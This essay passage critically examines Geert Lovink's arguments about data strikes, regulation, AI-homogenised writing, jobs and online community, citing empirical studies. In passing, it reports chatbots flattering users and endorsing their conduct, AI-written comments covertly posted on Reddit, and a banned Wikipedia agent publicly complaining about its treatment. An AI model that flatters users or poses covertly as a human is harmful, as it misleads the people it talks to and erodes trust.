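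On nettime, John Preston (2022) asked Lovink whether all data were bad and, if not, which were. Lovink's reply in May (2022) was a good deal milder than the essay. He said he meant data as a "regime", which the powerful mostly use for extraction or surveillance. He conceded that even his best friends work with data, and recalled that his own institute had published a collection on using it for good.

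Some evidence supports him. Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethical AI team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. But her earlier work is evidence against him. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru showed in *Gender Shades* that commercial face-analysis systems misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The companies improved their systems, and in June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to American police. None of this ended racial capitalism, but that is a lot to demand, and a data strike would not end it either. Lovink (2026) has not softened his view. In June 2026, in *Interview with German Media Theorist Anna-Verena Nosthoff on Cybernetics and Criticism*, he referred to a "powerless 'AI ethics' funding wave".

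### Could a data strike work?

Lovink opposed data collection before he connected the idea with chatbots. In the April 2022 essay, he asks for "data prevention, not protection", meaning that nobody should collect the data at all. He also predicts "peak data", after which extraction would decline because people had lost faith in it. The opposite happened because LLMs made old text more valuable. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also announced "peak data" in December 2024, but he meant that developers were running out of internet data to train on.

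In July 2023 Lovink proposed a "planetary data strike" against AI firms: "No data for you, my dear AI, sort it out yourself." Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen had already simulated something similar in *"Data Strikes"* (2019), using MovieLens, a collection of a million film ratings by about 6,000 people. They removed the ratings of groups of different sizes and measured how much worse a recommendation system became. They concluded that strikes could be effective, but with trade-offs for the organisers. In 2021 Vincent and Hecht simulated users giving their data to a competitor instead. In some cases, 20% of users were enough to bring a small competitor 80% of the way to the original company's best performance.

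A data strike can hurt a film recommender more easily than an LLM, because the recommender needs fresh ratings from the people it serves. An LLM can serve someone who has never written anything online. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, so one person's posts make little difference. Strikers also can't take back data that developers have already copied.

Website owners have come closest to a strike. *Consent in Crisis* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) found that in a single year, restrictions on crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, had closed off about 5% of all the text in one widely used training collection and more than 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers. This refusal is sizeable,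 but it came from site owners, who often wanted to charge for access. The New York Times is suing OpenAI but has licensed its articles to Amazon, which in a labour dispute would be called breaking the strike.

Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, weakens the threat further. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason largely from rewards for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, with little new human writing. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Nature*, however, that models deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on their own output, though later work found that keeping the original human data largely prevents this. Developers also still want current news, expert knowledge and records of how people use their products. A strike by journalists, specialists or paying customers would therefore hurt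 them more than a planetary strike by everyone else.

*Resistance in the data-driven society* (2024) distinguishes defensive from productive resistance to data collection. A strike is defensive, and Lovink's other remedies are attempts at productive resistance.

### Tools, disdain and drones

Lovink's remedies are more coherent than they look. A strike would cut off the data, and separating technology from finance would cut off the money for growth at any cost. Lovink considers this separation necessary because a European alternative without venture capital "will remain niche and go nowhere". For AI, venture capital is only part of the problem, because Google and Meta can pay for data centres with advertising revenue. Europe can still build AI without venture capital. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model that they had trained on a public supercomputer,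 leaving out sites that had opted out of AI crawling. It is much weaker than the leading commercial models, so Lovink may still be right that such alternatives will remain niche.

The tools approach concerns habits. "Use it—and then put it away," Lovink told Çolak. He told Wijhenke that people once used social media for a purpose, such as organising something for the football club, and that designers then turned it into one big interruption machine. He would remove likes, follower counts and news from the platforms. By this standard, a chatbot that responds only when asked is a better tool than Instagram, but its owners may change how it works. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse, which sends subscribers updates they haven't asked for, and in January 2026 it announced advertising in ChatGPT.

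Lovink hopes cultural disdain will make people want to put the tool away, much as he hopes a later generation will make the phone uncool. It is unclear how this would start. He told De Angelis that a mass exodus from platforms would only happen "during a period of shock". Seven months later he told Wijhenke that everyone was waiting for a sudden collapse that wouldn't come.

Lovink's model for the technology itself is Ukraine, where artists, designers and programmers turned a consumer drone into something powerful. He takes this as a reminder that technology can become "tactical and smaller" as well as larger, and he points out that an enemy can bomb a central facility in a minute. By "tactical" he means that the situation should prescribe the tools, as he told Luquet-Gad. But the drones are an odd model for independence, because they relied heavily on Chinese parts and on a state that bought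 them by the million. Small open-weight models that run on a laptop would be a closer match, though they too depend on a large company to train them.

### Regulation and break-ups

Lovink is less hostile to law than his slogans suggest, though he rejects rules that leave ownership as it is. *Stuck on the Platform* says there will be no revolution "based only on regulation and fines", which still allows them a part in one. In an interview where Scolari quoted this line to him, Lovink demanded an immediate ban on lobbying in Brussels and the removal of corporations like Google from internet governance bodies. He added that "monopolies can be broken up within months". Most of these measures are ones only states can carry out.

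Nettime reader Carlo von lynX (2022) replied to the 2022 essay, agreeing with Lovink's conclusions but arguing for regulation. Saying "we" shouldn't do something almost never works, von lynX wrote, until a legislator forbids it for everyone and someone can enforce the ban. Crawler blocking supports this point, because the usual opt-out is a text file that a crawler can ignore. The EU's AI Act has more force than any voluntary strike. It obliges developers of general-purpose models to respect copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

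Lovink's side replies that companies help write the law, and Nosthoff told him that legal systems are too slow for these technologies. She suggested a ban on lobbying and wanted people to design systems democratically from the start, which would leave less to regulate.

Slowness is an even bigger problem for break-ups. The American government sued AT&T in 1974, and the company split up in 1984. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025. A new law could move faster, but neither case is a precedent for a break-up "within months". A break-up also wouldn't make chips cheaper. But it could separate Google's AI models from its search engine, or stop Meta from passing Instagram posts to its AI developers. Either would be a more direct way than a data strike to cut the connection Lovink objects to.

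## What does he say AI does to writing, work and social life?

Lovink also thinks AI produces dull writing, puts people out of work and leaves users alone with a machine. Breaking up Google or Meta would not address these complaints. He gives each one a few sentences, mostly written in 2026, and cites no research, though a good deal now exists.

### "Boring and flat"

Lovink's complaint about what AI does to writing depends on his view of media. He told Çolak that media "mediate and slow down information flows". They select and filter, and people use them to make stories out of the world's chaos. Summarising software is promoted as doing this better, he said, "but its biases make all its results boring and flat". He didn't say which biases he meant. Newspaper editors have biases too, and some of the most biased papers are fun to read, so his argument works only if the software's bias pushes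 every text in the same direction.

Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots, and had each of 25 models answer 100 of them 50 times. They then measured how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, even at settings meant to encourage variety. Answers from different companies' models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river and most of the rest to a weaver.

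This is good evidence that AI's results are alike, but weaker evidence that they are boring. Someone who asks for one metaphor sees only one about a river, and may like it. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories, some of them with ideas from an LLM. Readers rated the assisted stories as better written, and AI ideas made the less creative writers' stories less boring. But the assisted stories were also more like one another. AI can apparently make individual texts livelier while making them duller as a group, and Lovink's phrase "all its results" doesn't distinguish between these effects.

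The sameness can also be reduced. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced part of it to the people who rate answers during training, who tend to prefer familiar text. This may be the bias Lovink was looking for. They got 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing by asking a model for several answers with a probability for each. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) found the reverse of Doshi and Hauser's result. In their experiment with more than 800 people, those who saw many AI-written ideas produced a more varied collection of ideas, though not better ones. In a conceptual paper on design, Heron, Aune and Gamboa argue that a "statistical conservatism" central to the models leads to a "cultural median". Zhang's result suggests that training and prompting also contribute a lot to the sameness.

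Research on LLM summaries offers the best support for Lovink. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 LLM summaries of scientific texts with the originals and, for some, with summaries by human experts. The LLM summaries were nearly five times as likely as the human ones to generalise too broadly, for example by turning a finding about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. Dropping such qualifications is flattening in a fairly exact sense. The newer models tended to do worse than the older ones.

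A deeper objection to AI writing could start from the sentence "Writing is both thinking and acting", which introduces an interview that Lovink and Lin (2023) published as *Optimist by Nature, Pessimist by Design*. If people find out what they think by writing, those who leave it to a chatbot lose a way of thinking as well as their own style. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays, and most of those who used ChatGPT couldn't correctly quote a sentence from what they had just written. The groups were small, though, and the task was artificial.

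The sentence comes from the unsigned introduction, and Lovink has not made this argument himself. The conversation mentions AI only in passing, for instance as "the latest AI toys". In his answers to Lin, he calls writing "a social activity" that involves teachers, editors, designers, printers and readers. That suggests asking instead which of these people a chatbot replaces.

He was much more sweeping in a short statement for a design debate in Eindhoven in October 2025, published by the Institute of Network Cultures (2025). He wrote that AI can criticise "neither you, nor itself" and that "it can barely add up". The second claim was already out of date, because models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. His claim about criticism is stronger. Chatbots will find faults in an argument if a user asks them to,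 but they tend to flatter. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 for this reason, and Lovink's suggestion that LLMs may end up as "timid courtesans" describes that version well.

### Designers, managers and the young

In *Web Design in the Age of AI* (March 2026), Lovink, who works at a design school, recalled that multimedia and web design had displaced graphic design, and that apps and platforms had overtaken web design within a decade. He expected AI to "at best shrink" the remaining fields to a minimum. In July he told Çolak that his school was "in tatters due to AI" and that the labour market would not need "prompt designers".

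*The No Design Manifesto* (2025), which Lovink wrote with three colleagues, including Gerritzen and Lorusso, says that prompting techniques change daily, while HTML, the language of web pages, has stayed largely stable for three decades. It would be hard to build a degree on a skill that goes out of date before the students graduate. Employers also seem to have lost interest in hiring prompt engineers. In a 2025 Microsoft survey of 31,000 people, "prompt engineer" came second to last among the new roles that companies were considering.

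But the manifesto also blames the state of design on budget cuts, on policymakers who expect designers to solve whatever problem is in fashion, and on costs that leave the art schools to students with wealthy parents. Lovink told Wijhenke that his own faculty had fallen into a gigantic trap over the last ten years by believing in quantity, and ChatGPT did not exist for most of that time. He gives no figures for enrolment or graduates' jobs. He described AI to Wijhenke mainly as a future danger. He called its use in education a *sterfhuisconstructie*, a Dutch term for rescuing the healthy parts of a company and letting the rest go under. He said schools would train people to abolish their own jobs, and then the degree programmes would close.

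Maisa Imamović, the web designer he interviewed in March, was more cheerful. Lovink asked her whether young people should still learn to program if AI was going to put web workers out of work. She answered, "Yes, yes, and yes". She described her students' delight when they published their first websites, and said that automation had only helped them reach this joy sooner. For her a website is "a thinking tool", and she doesn't try to compete with AI on technique. This is a good reason to learn to code, but it doesn't answer the question about jobs. She accepts that she may lose access to the industry by working this way.

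The data on designers are mixed. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that job posts for graphic design and 3D modelling on a large freelance platform fell by about 17% relative to posts for manual work after image generators came out. In the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, employers expected graphic designers to be among the fastest-declining occupations up to 2030 and interface designers among the fastest-growing. An employers' forecast is weak evidence, but this one doesn't suggest that all the fields on Lovink's list will shrink.

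Lovink's other claim about work was that "what is happening now is the elimination of middle-management jobs". He didn't explain why managers would go first, though perhaps he was thinking of how much of their work is passing on and summarising information. Large companies have cut managers, but not always because of AI. Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, partly to remove layers of management, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said they were "not even really AI-driven, not right now". Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) examined 285,000 American firms and found that junior employment fell in firms that adopted generative AI, compared with those that didn't, while senior employment kept rising. Their senior group is broader than middle management, but this is still the opposite of what one would expect if Lovink were right.

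Most of the 2026 research is also about young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

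These results can be reconciled. A gap can open between young people in exposed jobs and their peers while total employment holds up, and a weak labour market can hurt beginners everywhere at the same time. None of the three studies settles what is happening to managers, but so far there is more evidence of harm to beginners such as Lovink's students.

Employers can also act on their beliefs about AI before it can do the work. In his Eindhoven statement, published by the Institute of Network Cultures, Lovink quoted his colleague Silvio Lorusso, who thought designers need not fear AI but might well fear "bosses and clients who think they know What AI Can Do". Blix and Glimmer make a similar point about threats and wages.

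Asked about the public sphere, Lovink told Çolak that he felt no pity for "the tumbling journalist class", which had looked down on the internet for decades. He expects independent investigative journalism to survive but doesn't say who will pay for it. This omission is odd, because he told Wijhenke that he still didn't know how young makers could earn a living.

### "Not community software"

In August 2026, Lovink wrote in *Note to Self* that machine learning and LLMs "politely avoid the techno-social". He wrote that they are "not community software" because the user meets "no online Other" and has nobody else nearby. He called such programs "autistic", a poor metaphor, since autistic people have built many online communities. He contrasted the programs with newsgroups, forums and mailing lists such as nettime.

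Lovink's 2022 exchange with John Preston on nettime, about whether all data are bad, shows how a mailing list differs from a chatbot. A chatbot could have asked Preston's question, but the other subscribers would not have read Lovink's answer, and Carlo von lynX could not have joined in to argue for regulation. Unlike a user alone with a chatbot, members of a list get to know one another's opinions, quarrel in front of an audience and have to agree on who may stay.

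Taken literally, the claim is already too strong. In November 2025 OpenAI introduced group chats, in which up to 20 people can talk to one another and to ChatGPT. Lovink also wrote that "in the AI imaginary there are no herds", but researchers have produced herds of AI agents. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had groups of LLM agents play a game in which pairs earned points for choosing the same name for something. The groups settled on shared names without central direction, and a small committed minority could make them switch. In January 2026 agents even had their own forum, Moltbook, where people were only supposed to watch.

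Lovink misses software that lets strangers form a group and govern it, and none of this provides it. A group chat with AI adds a machine to a conversation among people who are already in touch. When AI enters a real community, it often makes trust harder. In early 2025 Reddit users learned that researchers had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a forum where people go to have their minds changed, so the "online Other" they had met there was a program.

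Early in 2026, strangers offered to fix Lovink's Wikipedia page, one of them for $800 and later for $600. Lovink told nettime in *paid Wikipedia editing services* (2026) that they might be real, or might be "fake, AI chatbots, scammers etc." He asked the artist Michael Mandiberg for advice and posted the reply, *Wikipedia, Paid Editors and AI* (2026). Mandiberg called the messages "clearly AI generated" and added that "AI makes spear phishing", or fraud tailored to one victim, "trivial". Wikipedia's volunteers told Lovink only that most such offers are scams.

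Wikipedia's editors have responded collectively by making rules. In March 2026 the English edition stopped letting people use LLMs to write articles, with exceptions for cautious copy-editing and translation. The policy, quoted in Dakota Free Press (2026), also warns editors not to punish someone merely for writing like an LLM. Editors banned an AI agent called Tom, which then published blog posts complaining about its treatment, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. These rules don't bring in new members, however, and an essay in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that new registrations had fallen from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. The essay called AI "an accelerant, not the fire", which is consistent with figures that start in 2016, before ChatGPT was released.

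### Companions and loneliness

*Note to Self* includes an unsourced item about a "cyber heartbreak" in China, where new regulations were leading companies to switch off companion features. It quotes a user of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, who called an AI lover "my spiritual pillar". Lovink adds no comment. The item shows how much people can miss a machine companion, and how they can lose it overnight because someone else runs it. Something similar happened in 2023, when the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic conversation. Many users grieved and found community on Reddit, where they comforted one another.

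Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that, right afterwards, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Longer studies are less encouraging. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier at the end and socialised less, but since they chose how much to use it, loneliness may have led them to use it more. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) had about 300 new students in Canada text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a supportive chatbot or keep a short journal for two weeks. Texting a student reduced loneliness, but texting the chatbot worked no better than keeping a journal.

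That last result is the best evidence for Lovink, because the other student was a stranger with no special skill at comforting people. A person may also be more likely than a chatbot to tell someone they are wrong. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, and that users who discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot became less willing to make up.

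Lovink might not welcome this support. He told Çolak that people should avoid "even social scientists, with their data and methods", and in October 2026 he called it "sad to see the medical establishment called in" to decide the future of media. Yet *Note to Self* asserts that a mental health crisis is growing, and he can hardly know that without such data.

His own theory also makes it hard to blame LLMs for the lack of community. In the same text he insists that social experiments come first and software follows, "not the other way round", so he thinks it is a mistake to start with a program like Mastodon, a decentralised alternative to Twitter. If so, the quality of chatbots wouldn't explain why people have stopped forming communities, and improving it wouldn't create new ones.

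### A posthumanist objection

Lovink's complaints all assume that one can tell fairly easily where the person ends and the machine begins. Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024) dispute that assumption in *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, though they mainly criticize the linguist Emily Bender, who with her colleagues called LLMs "stochastic parrots". In her view, meaning connects words with what a speaker intends and with the world outside language. She argues that LLMs learn only from the words, so readers who sense a mind behind the output are imagining it. She fears that people who treat machines as human will end up treating each other like machines.

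Celis Bueno and Markelj reply that this treats people as independent beings who pick up passive tools. They borrow from the philosopher Jacques Derrida the idea that writing shapes the speaker as well as recording thoughts. Bernard Stiegler extended this to all technology, arguing that humans became human by using tools. They argue that critics should therefore study the systems of people and machines that produce users instead of defending a boundary between humans and technology.

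This criticism applies to some of what Lovink says. "Use it—and then put it away" assumes that using the tool doesn't change the person. He also likes Douglas Rushkoff's phrase "Team Human", which draws the kind of line between humans and machines that they distrust. He draws another such line when he says flatly that AI can't criticise.

Elsewhere, Lovink says that media shape people's minds. He told Çolak, following the German theorist Friedrich Kittler, that the printing press made the middle class receptive to Romantic poetry, and he has argued for years that social media affect their users' psyches. His complaint about LLMs is that no other user is present. It doesn't depend on Bender's theory of meaning, because it would apply even if the models understood every word.

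The two sides are also close professionally. Lovink's institute published their first collection and, in June 2026, a sequel by Markelj, Gunderson and colleagues, *Vectoral Agents 2*, which includes an essay by Celis Bueno on cybernetics. Their objection usefully corrects the idea that users can simply decide to treat AI as a tool. But if technology shapes people as deeply as they say, it matters even more who owns it, and Lovink offers much more on ownership than a theory of distributed authorship does.
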